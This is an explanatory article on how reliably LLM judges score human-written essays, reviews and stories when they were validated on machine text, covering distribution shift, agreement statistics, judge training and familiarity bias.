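# Using LLM judges on human-written text: the distribution-shift problem

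## LLM judges and the change from machine to human text

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, used to score or compare texts. Researchers developed the method mainly to evaluate other language models, because paying people to read thousands of model answers is slow and expensive. Schools and scientific conferences now use it on human writing. Good results on model answers do not show that a judge will work well on student essays.

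### What a judge receives and returns

In their survey of LLM judging, *From Generation to Judgment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) express the process as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where the judge J receives n candidate texts (C₁ to Cₙ) with instructions and returns a result R. The result is usually a score for one candidate or a choice of the better text for two, and it can be a ranking for more.

Scoring a single text is the form of judging that takes the least computation, but language models tend to return whole numbers, and often the same one, so many texts tie. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) reduces ties by multiplying each possible score by the probability the model gives it and adding the results, Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ. If the model gives probability 0.6 to a 3 and 0.4 to a 4, the text receives 3.4.

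In the pairwise form, the judge receives two texts and picks the better one or declares a tie, but the order of the texts can change its answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) presented pairs of very similar answers in both orders and found that GPT-4, the most consistent of their three judges, gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. They addressed this by running every comparison in both orders and counting a win only when the same answer won both times. Pairwise judging also takes much more computation as texts are added, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of texts.

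The third form adds a rubric, a written description of what each criterion means and what each score level requires. In the G-EVAL prompt for news summaries, the judge receives the article, the summary and a definition of one criterion, such as coherence, scored from 1 to 5. The judge first generates its own list of evaluation steps, then fills in a form with the score, and repeats the procedure for the next criterion. A judge can also use a rubric to give a single overall score. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, gave 22 LLMs the official rubric for American school essays and asked each for one score from 1 to 6 with a short rationale.

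Zheng and colleagues also tested giving the judge a reference answer, which cut GPT-4's failures on mathematics questions from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20. The method has limited use for essays and stories, which rarely have a correct answer to compare against.

### How researchers validated judges on model outputs

One of the main datasets for testing LLM judges is older than the judges themselves. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, wanted to know which automatic metrics agree with people about the quality of summaries. They took 100 news articles, collected summaries of each from 16 summarisation systems, and had five crowd workers and three experts rate every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. That makes 12,800 annotations, all of them on system outputs. (Several systems worked by copying sentences out of the article, so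 some of this "machine text" consists of journalists' sentences that a machine selected.)

The raters saw one human-written summary per article, the reference summary from the dataset. The experts gave these references a mean coherence score of 3.26, compared with 4.18 for one of the better systems. These scores don't show that human prose is less coherent in general, because many of the references were bullet points joined into a paragraph, and some contained links and teasers for other articles.

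SummEval was already available when LLM judges arrived. Liu and colleagues reported a Spearman correlation of 0.514 between G-EVAL and SummEval's expert ratings, higher than for any earlier metric. In their critical review *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) observe that early work on LLM judges relied mainly on this sort of evidence. Measurement theorists call it convergent validity, meaning that a new measure counts as valid if it correlates with an accepted one. The reviewers also found that papers using SummEval had changed its definition of fluency and replaced its five-point scale with scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, so the judges and the original raters were not always given the same task.

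Zheng and colleagues supplied the other half of the early evidence by testing GPT-4 as a judge of chatbot answers. They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, voted on which of two answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with these raters 85% of the time, while the raters agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. The study also used a sample of 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. GPT-4 agreed with the visitors 87% of the time, excluding ties. Agreement rose from about 70% when the two models were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was much better.

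These are good results for ranking chatbots, which was Zheng and colleagues' goal. Every text in both collections came from a model.

### The uses on human text

Essay marking is the oldest of the new uses. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* cites a synthesis of 65 studies in which agreement between LLMs and human raters ranged from none to almost perfect. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports one of the more encouraging results, that several LLMs scored national exam essays about as consistently as human raters. In England and Wales, the company No More Marking uses pairwise comparison, in which teachers and AI judges choose the better of two pupils' texts and a program turns the choices into a rank order and scaled scores. Tushara (2026), in *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays*, reports that Singapore's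 education ministry has a tool called Markly that helps teachers write feedback on essays in geography and other subjects.

Official uses of AI in peer review have so far not included scoring. The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence gave each of 22,977 submissions one AI review, with no score or recommendation, which *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes as additional input for the human reviewers. ICML, a machine-learning conference, offered authors private AI feedback on about 4,500 papers before the 2026 deadline. Unofficial use does include scoring. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 21% of the reviews at a recent leading AI conference were machine-generated. These reviews, which nobody had validated as judgments, gave scores a full point higher on average.

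Fiction is the third area. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) had both an LLM and human readers score human and machine stories on 11 dimensions of creativity. According to the survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), LLM ratings correlate highly with human ones when the task is to rank story generators against each other, but only moderately to weakly on single stories. Averaging over many stories reduces the effect of the judge's errors, but this does not help a pupil or an author who submits one text.

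### Distribution shift

In *Can Language Models Evaluate Human Written Text?*, Kim and Kim (2024) raised an early, general worry that because people write differently from machines, a method that works on machine text may not work on human text. In machine learning, this is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to test a system and the data it is later used on.

For any text, let J be the judge's score, Q the human rating (in practice the average over several raters), and S the source, either human or machine. Validation on MT-Bench or SummEval estimates how J relates to Q when S = machine. A teacher needs to know how J relates to Q when S = human, which may be different.

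Two quite different things can change between the sources. Let F stand for the features of a text that might affect a score, such as its length, tone, layout and choice of words. The joint distribution of features and ratings then splits into two factors:

P(F, Q | S) = P(F | S) × P(Q | F, S)

The first factor describes which texts occur. If only this factor changes (covariate shift), human raters treat a given feature the same way in both sources, but some features common in human writing hardly appeared in the validation set, so nobody knows how the judge responds to them. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025), a study of methods for detecting machine text, illustrates the difference between the sources. In its feature space, the average distance was 0.47 between human texts and 0.30 between LLM texts, while the distance between the two groups was 1.60. The study measured these distances for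 detection, so they may not matter to a judge.

Perplexity is a more common way of measuring one part of this difference, namely how predictable a text is to a given language model. The model reads the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. For a text of N tokens w₁, …, w_N,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

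Suppose a sentence has four tokens and the model gives each a probability of 1/2. The perplexity is 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens at every step. If the last token is instead a surprising one with probability 1/32, the perplexity rises to 4. Perplexity depends on the model as well as the text, and another model may give the same token a higher probability. Perplexity matters here because a judge may score predictable text higher than human raters do, a tendency called familiarity bias.

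The second factor, P(Q | F, S), describes what the criterion means for a text with given features. Statisticians call a change in this factor concept shift. For example, a rater scoring coherence will mark down a digression in a news summary, but a sensible rater will accept the same digression in a personal essay if it serves the essay. If a judge scores the coherence of essays as if they were summaries, more examples of digressive essays will not help unless they come with ratings that apply the criterion as it should be applied to essays.

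Neither change makes a judge wrong by itself. A judge will still work on human text if its scores depend on features that mean the same thing in human and machine text, but measurements are needed to tell whether a particular judge does.

### Measuring agreement

Studies often compare LLM judges with human raters using Spearman's correlation (ρ), Kendall's tau (τ) or Cohen's kappa (κ). Spearman's correlation measures how closely the ranks of the two sets of scores match, from −1 for reversed order to 1 for identical order. Kendall's tau is the share of text pairs that judge and raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Cohen's kappa measures how often judge and raters give exactly the same label, corrected for the matches expected by chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level.

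Plain kappa treats a near miss like a gross error, so essay researchers prefer quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. On a scale with K levels it is

κ_w = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

where Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays to which the raters gave i and the judge gave j, and Eᵢⱼ is the number one would expect if the two sets of scores were unrelated. Rangel and Davalos cite 0.70 as the level that operational essay scoring requires.

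The choice among these statistics can change how good a judge appears. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) uses Spearman correlation for graded ratings and Cohen's kappa for categories, which is reasonable, but the two are sensitive to different errors. Ties can also distort the results. When Liu and colleagues removed the probability weighting from G-EVAL, it returned whole numbers with many ties, and its Kendall's tau on SummEval rose from 0.418 to 0.446 although its Spearman correlation fell slightly. They warn that the higher tau does not reflect a better judge.

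### Three ways to fail

Two hypothetical judges both match the raters exactly on machine text. Each then scores the same five student essays from 1 to 6.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' scores | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Judge's scores | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4, 2, 6, 3, 5 |
| Mean of J − Q | −1 | 0 |
| Spearman's ρ | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Kendall's τ | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Cohen's κ | −0.19 | −0.25 |
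| Quadratic weighted κ | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Judge A scores every human text one point too low but still ranks them perfectly. This error is a source offset, which is the mean of J − Q among texts from one source. The offset is −1 for human text and 0 for machine text, so the offset gap (machine minus human) is +1. A teacher can safely use Judge A to find the best essay, but if the pass mark is 3, the judge's scores will fail a pupil who deserved to pass. In a competition open to both sources, a human story that readers rate 5 will tie with a machine story that they rate 4. Spearman and Kendall correlations don't detect this error, and quadratic weighted kappa is still well above 0.70.

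Offsets of this kind occur in both directions. Rangel and Davalos tested 18 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and found mean differences from the human raters of −0.49 to +0.28 points, with 12 of the 18 scoring below the raters. A mean offset near zero can hide errors that cancel out. Kimi-K2.6 had an offset of −0.01, but its scores, like those of all the other models, clustered in the middle of the scale, too high for weak essays and too low for strong ones. The essays all came from students, so these figures give the offset only for human text, and the offset gap remains unknown.

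Judge B has no offset, so its average mark is exactly right. But it has lost within-source agreement, meaning that its scores barely follow the raters' among the human texts. It places the second-weakest essay last and the middling one first. Subtracting a constant would correct Judge A's scores but not Judge B's.

In the third failure, criterion mismatch, the judge bases its score on something other than the rubric's criterion. For example, a rubric might define coherence as how well the ideas connect, without mentioning tone. Two pupils write letters whose ideas connect equally well, one formal and one chatty, and the raters give both a 5. The judge gives the formal letter a 5 and the chatty one a 3. If the machine texts in the validation set were all formal, validation would not have revealed the penalty for chattiness.

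A mismatch may look like either of the other two failures, depending on the texts. If every pupil writes chattily, all the scores fall by the same amount and the result looks like Judge A. If half of them do, the ranking gets worse and the result looks more like Judge B. A mismatch can also be invisible in the agreement figures. If the raters also mark down a chatty tone, despite the rubric, then J equals Q on every letter, the offset is zero and every correlation is 1, even though the judge is still penalising something the criterion excludes. Bavaresco and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their method, noting that human annotators and LLMs may agree because similar biases affect both. Finding such a mismatch requires rewriting the chatty letter in formal prose, without changing its ideas, and checking whether the coherence score changes.

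## What a judge learns from the texts it is trained on

Every LLM judge begins with pretraining, in which a model is trained to predict the tokens in a very large collection of text. People wrote most of this text, so a judge has usually read more essays, novels and letters than any teacher. But these texts carry no grades in pretraining. The collection presumably includes some book reviews and comments on pupils' work, but the model is trained only to predict the words in those too.

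Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers fine-tune the model, which means that they continue its training on a smaller, selected set of examples, here instructions with good answers. Most then use preferences. People or other models compare two answers to the same request, and the developers train a reward model, which gives a text a numerical score r, to reproduce the choices. A common training objective is the Bradley–Terry loss:

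loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31. Training changes the reward model's parameters to reduce this loss. The developers then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the aim is to improve a model, the answers compared are normally model outputs.

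Many judges get no further training, and users prompt them to grade. Others go through a third stage, fine-tuning on graded responses. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the main methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the judge learns to copy the correct judgments of a stronger "teacher" model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns to prefer the teacher's correct judgments to its incorrect ones. Reinforcement learning rewards the judge for reaching the right verdict, without using the teacher's explanations.

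A judge can therefore read vast amounts of human prose and still learn to grade only machine text. It learns from pretraining which features human text tends to have, P(F | S = human), but it learns from graded examples how features relate to quality, P(Q | F, S), only for the sources those examples come from. If digressions occurred only in bad chatbot answers among its graded examples, it may mark them down in personal essays too. It may also generalise correctly, but its training guarantees neither result.

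### Prometheus

Prometheus is a good example of a fine-tuned judge because Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) published every step of its training. They wanted a free, open replacement for GPT-4 that could apply any rubric a user supplied. They wrote 50 rubrics and had GPT-4 expand them to 1,000. GPT-4 then wrote 20 instructions for each rubric and five responses to each instruction, one for every score from 1 to 5, with feedback explaining the score. The resulting dataset, the Feedback Collection, contains 20,000 instructions and 100,000 graded responses.

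The researchers kept the responses at each score similar in length and equal in number, so that the judge could not learn to favor longer answers or guess the most common score. They used the collection to fine-tune Llama-2-Chat, an open-weight chatbot from Meta. The resulting judge, Prometheus, reads the instruction, the response, the rubric and a reference answer that would score 5, then writes its feedback before giving a score.

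In this dataset, the score came before the text. A response with a score of 2 is GPT-4's attempt to write something that deserves a 2, and no reader had to judge it poor. Weak student essays may have other faults, such as losing track of the argument or bad spelling, which GPT-4 may imitate poorly or not at all. This was acceptable for the intended use, since Kim and colleagues deliberately limited the data to situations in which someone is talking to an LLM.

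The validation of Prometheus also used only responses written by models. On 45 rubrics, the larger Prometheus model's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.897 with human ratings, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Other researchers have since applied the Prometheus pipeline to student texts.

### Newer models and new questions

Singh and colleagues tested how a fine-tuned judge performs on text from a source that was not in its training data. They used questions with known answers, including 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems from the DeepScaleR dataset and multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects from the MMLU-Pro dataset. Nine open-weight models answered each question 20 times. On the mathematics problems, four older or smaller models were right in 17 to 26% of attempts, and five mostly newer ones were right in 42 to 50%. The researchers called the first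 group weak and the second strong.

They then paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model, so that every pair had an objectively better member, and fine-tuned some judges on weak pairs and others on strong pairs. Three base models and three training methods (SFT, DPO and a combination) gave nine judges of each kind. Let Acc_strong(J_weak) be the accuracy on strong pairs of a judge trained on weak pairs. Two of the study's measures are then

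FutureProof = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak)

RefreshAdvantage = Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak)

On mathematics, FutureProof was negative for all nine judges, from −0.9 to −6.2 percentage points. That alone does not show that the training texts were the cause, because strong models' mistakes may be harder to spot. But RefreshAdvantage, which keeps the test the same and changes only the training, was positive in all nine cases, from 0.3 to 7.6 points. Eight of the nine judges trained on strong pairs also did better on strong pairs than on weak ones, which is further evidence that difficulty alone does not explain the results. With few exceptions, judges were most accurate on the kind of text they had trained on.

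Some of the loss was easy to repair. Three DPO judges trained on weak pairs were at first 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4 points less accurate on strong pairs than judges trained on strong pairs from the start. After further training on strong pairs, the gaps shrank to 3.3, 0 and 0.7 points.

New questions reduced the judge's accuracy more than new models did. To measure the effect of new questions, Singh and colleagues kept the source of the answers the same and compared the judge's accuracy on new answers to questions from its training data with its accuracy on questions it had never seen. Accuracy was lower on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 10.2 points.

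These experiments test a shift from one group of models to another, with no human text and with questions that have one correct answer. They therefore bear on human essays and stories only by analogy. A pupil's essay probably differs more from a judge's training data than one model's answers differ from another's, which suggests a larger drop in performance. But the judge's pretraining data already included human prose, which may help. The finding about questions may carry over more directly, because teachers often set essay topics that no judge has trained on.

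### Scorers built on human essays

Long before LLM judges existed, testing companies trained automatic essay scorers on human essays. When such a scorer is used on machine-written text, the distribution shift is in the opposite direction, and researchers know exactly which essays the scorer was trained on.

The Educational Testing Service (ETS) runs the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study, and scores its essays with both human raters and a program called e-rater. E-rater, which is not a language model, measures features such as grammatical errors, the number and length of an essay's parts, and average word length. Its developers calibrated it on human essays. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) had each of ten LLMs write 100 essays on each of two GRE topics, 2,000 in all. Both e-rater and professional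 GRE raters scored the essays from 0 to 6, and the human raters did not know that machines had written any of them.

| Essays written by | Raters' mean | e-rater's mean | Source offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | +0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 | +0.48 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.42 | 5.00 | +0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 | +0.79 |
| Bard | 4.02 | 4.71 | +0.69 |
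| Vicuna | 3.88 | 4.55 | +0.67 |
| Mistral | 3.85 | 4.53 | +0.68 |
| Koala | 3.79 | 4.45 | +0.66 |
| Llama 1 13B | 1.82 | 4.04 | +2.22 |

Here the shift raised scores by 0.77 points on average, but only the top two models swapped places in the ranking. The largest error was on the worst essays. Human raters gave 36.5% of the Llama 1 essays a 0 or a 1, while e-rater gave only 2% of them such a score and gave a third of them a 5. The table covers only machine essays, but Zhong and colleagues cite earlier work in which e-rater agreed well with human raters on human essays. If e-rater's offset on human essays is near zero, the offset gap is close to +0.77.

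Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, an article for ETS, explains the inflated scores. Human writers who make few language errors also tend to reason well, so a program that can't measure reasoning can use errors as an indirect sign of it. LLMs break this link by producing nearly faultless language around thin arguments, which is a case of concept shift. On e-rater's measure of punctuation, capitalisation and similar errors, where 0 means none, a sample of human GRE essays averaged −0.103, while essays from the ten models averaged between −0.010 and −0.050. A judge trained on machine text could make the opposite mistake if all its examples have clean spelling, because it would have no evidence of how much a misspelling should count.

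The shift does not always raise scores, however. In *When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation*, Bevilacqua, Oketch and colleagues (2023) collected 15,437 human essays, most by American school pupils and the rest from an English-language exam, and 3,023 essays that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote on the same topics. They trained seven scorers on human essays only, then used them to score both human and GPT essays. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5, adjusted for essay length and topic. It omits the seventh scorer, which the researchers left out of their plots.

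| Scorer | What it starts with | Higher mean score |
|---|---|---|
| SVR, XGBoost | Word lists, sentence and word lengths | Human essays, by 10–15% |
| CNN, GRU (small neural networks) | A fixed set of word representations | Human essays, by about 26–32% |
| BERT, RoBERTa (pretrained language models) | Pretraining on books, Wikipedia and, for RoBERTa, web text | GPT essays, by 10–15% |

All these scorers learned to grade from the same human essays, so the training essays can't explain why the results point in opposite directions. Bevilacqua and colleagues suggest that pretraining may explain it. BERT and RoBERTa share some of their pretraining text with the GPT models, which may make GPT prose familiar to them. As evidence, they report that BERT gave weight to words that occurred in the GPT essays but never in its training essays, such as "bronte" and "antagonists". This evidence is weak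 because the weight a model gives a word internally need not affect the score. Also, most of the words that best distinguished the two sources received more weight from BERT in human essays than in GPT essays.

The researchers also mention a simpler possibility, that the GPT essays may have deserved the higher marks BERT and RoBERTa gave them, since these two models were the most accurate scorers of human essays. Nobody rated the GPT essays, so the study measures only how far each scorer's marks differ between human and GPT essays and can't give an offset gap. It does show that training on human essays alone doesn't stop a scorer from giving machine text higher marks.

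Training on machine-written text does not necessarily make a model worse at scoring human essays. In *Augmenting AI scoring of essays with GPT-generated responses*, Zhang, Badola and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write essays that resembled students' essays in their surface features. Scoring models trained with these essays performed about as well as models trained on student essays, although the results varied with the topic and the amount of training data. The GPT essays imitated student writing, unlike the texts in the Feedback Collection, which were answers to a chatbot's user. How closely the training texts resemble the texts to be graded may therefore matter more than whether a human or a machine wrote them.

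### Training judges on human writing

A more direct approach is to train a judge on human texts and readers' verdicts on them. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) took stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to a shared prompt and vote for the ones they like. It trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of stories posted before 2023 and tested them on 2,480 pairs of later ones, counting the story with more votes as the better. The best of these models agreed with the votes in 78% of pairs. Among judges without this training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much larger model, did best at 73%, while small open-weight models agreed in only 56 to 60% of pairs. Guessing would give 50%.

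The gain depended on selecting the pairs carefully. An older story has had more time to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues used only pairs in which the more popular story was also the newer one. They also removed pairs until the more popular story was the longer one in half of them. When they trained a small reward model without the date rule, its accuracy levelled off at 65%. With the date rule but no balancing for length, it reached 70% but strongly preferred the longer story, even with over a million training pairs.

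This is the clearest case of training on human writing helping a judge of human writing, but it is less clear what the reward models learned. They were trained on years of votes from the forum that supplied the test, so part of their five-point lead over Claude may come from fitting that forum's taste. People outside the forum seem to share some of that taste, though, since paid readers also tended to agree with the best reward model's choices among new stories by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

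Edits by experts are another source of human judgment. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, 2025) used 1,282 machine-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited. They trained reward models on 1,000 pairs of original and edited paragraphs, always treating the edited version as better, and tested them on 4,729 comparisons that included human, machine and mixed pairs. The best model chose the better text 74% of the time. LLMs without this training scored below 50% or only a few points above it, and they did especially badly when one text was human-written and the other machine-written.

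A reward model that Chakrabarty and colleagues trained on paragraphs did about as well as guessing when it judged whole stories. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of 1,133 sets of four stories, in which a judge must pick the best story in each set. The model picked correctly in 24.0% of the sets. Its training paragraphs were only 150 to 400 words long, which may be part of the reason.

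Xia and colleagues also trained their own judge, StoryReward, on about 100,000 pairs. Their initial method used human stories as the good examples and machine stories as the bad ones, and accuracy on the test stayed below 30%. They think the two kinds of text differed so much on the surface that the model learned to tell them apart but learned little about quality.

The final training set made this shortcut harder to use. About 6,000 pairs consisted of two human stories, with the more widely read one labeled as better. In another 30,000, an LLM had damaged a human story in a limited way, for example by changing the ending. About 10,000 pairs contained two machine continuations of a human story, one of them written with the real continuation as a guide. The rest were ordinary pairs of machine stories. Training on this set raised the accuracy of the base model, Qwen3-8B, from 53.5% to 75.0%,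 compared with 66.3% for GPT-4o.

To measure how much the human material contributed, the researchers replaced one kind of pair at a time with the same number of machine-written pairs. Accuracy fell to 69.9% without the damaged human stories. Replacing the guided continuations lowered accuracy by only 2.2 points, and replacing the pairs of human stories lowered it by only 1.1. The human writing helped, but most of the improvement remained when any one kind of pair was replaced.

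The 75.0% is harder to interpret because 509 of the 1,133 test sets contain one human story and three by LLMs, and the human story is always the right answer. Annotators confirmed this for each set, and the researchers dropped 91 doubtful ones. A model that had only learned to recognise human writing would get all 509 right. Existing judges, however, do worse on sets with a human story. One LLM scoring method found the best story in 94% of the all-machine sets but in only 54% of those with a human story.

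StoryReward has learned to do more than recognise human authors. When it chose among 16 stories by the same LLM, human annotators ranked its choice below a rival reward model's in fewer than 30% of cases. But the stories it picked had more uneven sentence lengths than the test's correct answers. Human prose typically mixes very short and very long sentences, and Xia and colleagues suspect that StoryReward may treat this mix as a sign of quality. A judge with this bias would overrate any story that has the mix, and an LLM can easily write one on request.

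## Unusual word choice and the predictability of a text

Language models usually assign lower probabilities to the words of a human text than to those of a comparable machine text. If LLM judges score less predictable text lower than human raters do, human writers lose marks for their wording. Researchers have measured the difference in predictability on several kinds of text, but most of the evidence on how predictability affects scores comes from machine text.

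### How predictable human text is

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a separate rule, the decoding method, picks one. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) compares the perplexity of human text with that of continuations of 5,000 web documents by GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model. Beam search, which looks for the continuation with the highest overall probability, produced text that was much more predictable (lower in perplexity) than human writing and often repeated one phrase many times. Pure sampling, which draws each token in proportion to its probability, produced text that was less predictable than human writing and often made no sense, because there are tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens and, although each is very unlikely, sampling picks one of them fairly often.

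Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.15, and thousands of others share the remaining 0.05, then with p = 0.95 the method discards the others and rescales the three to about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16. With a suitable value of p, it produced text with about the same perplexity as human writing. In 2019, machine text could therefore be more or less predictable than human text, depending on the decoding method.

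More recent models write predictably even with pure sampling. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) used short stories from *The New Yorker* and from writing workshops. For each sentence of a story, a model was given everything before it and generated its own next sentence with the same number of tokens. The model then assigned probabilities to both sentences. Across 28 open-weight models, the perplexity of the human sentences was 2.76 to 8.82 times as high as that of the model's own. Part of this gap could arise because each model was scoring text it had just produced, but the gap remained when Sui used a separate model as the scorer and measures less sensitive to this problem.

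The models in this experiment wrote only one sentence at a time, always after a human-written passage, so their odd word choices could not accumulate as they did in GPT-2's longer continuations. This may explain some of the change since 2019. Post-training also had an effect, as the gap was larger for models trained to follow instructions than for their base models. Most LLM judges are instruction-following models.

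The difference is smaller in more ordinary writing. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) used GPT-2 to measure perplexity on 200 samples from M4, a dataset for testing detectors of machine text. Human text averaged 40.0 and machine text 30.2. The standard deviations, 19.3 and 12.2, were both larger than the difference between the averages, so many of the human texts were more predictable than many of the machine texts. Sui also found a difference in other kinds of writing, but it was larger in fiction, and larger in the *New Yorker* stories than in the workshop stories.

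### Rare words and unpredictable words

In several comparisons, human text was less predictable than LLM text even though its words were more common. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) reports that LLM texts use longer, rarer and more varied words than their human counterparts, yet have a 6.51% lower mean surprisal (the negative logarithm of a word's probability in context). *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports the same pattern in passages from several search datasets. The LLM passages had lower perplexity in every dataset, but their words were slightly rarer, measured by how few documents contain each word.

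The two findings are compatible because frequency is a property of a word, while predictability depends on the words around it. "Photosynthesis" is a rare word but easy to predict after "plants turn sunlight into energy through". Every word in "the meeting was a wet sock" is common, but "sock" is very hard to predict.

The vocabulary of machine text has also changed. *A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection* (Wu, Zhan et al., 2023) described it as more limited than that of human text. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (Kendro and Maloney, 2025) compared four ChatGPT models with 240 human writers on six measures, including how often words repeat and how evenly they are spread through the text. The models differed from the human writers on all six, and the two newest, o4-mini and GPT-4.5, differed most. GPT-4.5 used a more diverse vocabulary than the older models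 even though its texts were shorter. The human writers' diversity did not vary with their education or with whether English was their first language.

A judge that simply marked down rare words would therefore penalise recent machine text more than human text. For human writers to lose marks, the judge must respond to words that are unexpected where they occur. Sui's preferred measure separates the two properties. For each token t in the new sentence, it takes

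ln P(t | story so far, sentence so far) − ln P(t | sentence so far)

A word that is merely rare has a low probability in both terms, so most of its rarity cancels out, leaving a measure of how much the story helps the model predict the word. The story helped less with the human sentences than with the models' own, by 1.44 to 2.60 units, which suggests that the human writers departed more often from what the model expected from the story.

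A word can be unexpected without seeming original to a reader. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) compared people's ratings of metaphor novelty with the surprisal that GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models assigned to the metaphors, and found only moderate correlations. Misspellings and proper names can also be hard to predict, but they don't make the writing more inventive.

### From word choice to a lower score

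Familiarity bias lowers the scores of human writing only if human text is less predictable to the judge, the judge gives less predictable text lower scores, and this drop is larger than any drop in human raters' scores. The last condition is necessary because garbled text is also hard to predict, and a judge should mark it down.

The corpus comparisons support the claim about predictability, although they often measured it with models other than the ones people use as judges. The early evidence on scores comes from studies of machine-written summaries and chatbot answers. None of those studies varied a text's predictability while keeping its quality the same, so they establish correlations but not causes.

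A simple model shows how large the effect on human text could be. Suppose that the judge's error depends on perplexity in the same way for both sources:

J − Q = a − b × ln(perplexity), with b > 0

The offset gap is then

b × (mean ln perplexity of human text − mean ln perplexity of machine text)

The average perplexity of human text in M4 is 1.32 times that of machine text. If b were 0.5 points on a five-point scale, human text would lose about 0.14 points relative to machine text at that ratio. At the ratios in the fiction experiment, it would lose between 0.5 and 1.1 points. This value of b is invented, and the losses would change in proportion to it, but the same bias should matter much more in a short-story competition than in a collection of encyclopedia articles.

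Familiarity bias would also reduce within-source agreement. Two pupils whose essays deserve the same mark would receive different marks if only one of them wrote in stock phrases.

### The first evidence, from news summaries

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, introduced familiarity bias to research on LLM judges, borrowing it from the psychology of human preferences. They had GPT-4 score the machine summaries in SummEval, which already had expert ratings, grouped the summaries by score, and calculated the mean perplexity of each group. They measured perplexity with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, because GPT-4 did not give access to the probabilities they needed. The table shows their results for coherence.

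| Coherence score | Mean perplexity, grouped by GPT-4's scores | Mean perplexity, grouped by experts' scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 7.03 |
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 |

The experts also tended to give higher scores to more predictable summaries, but the trend was much stronger for GPT-4. The summaries it rated 5 had a mean perplexity of 5.34, compared with 6.36 for those the experts rated 5.

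Stricter scoring by GPT-4 could explain only part of the pattern. If GPT-4 gave fewer 5s than the experts, its top group would contain only the very best summaries, which might be especially predictable. But a stricter judge would also give low scores to many ordinary summaries, which should bring the perplexity of its low groups closer to the average. GPT-4's low groups instead had higher perplexity than the experts' low groups.

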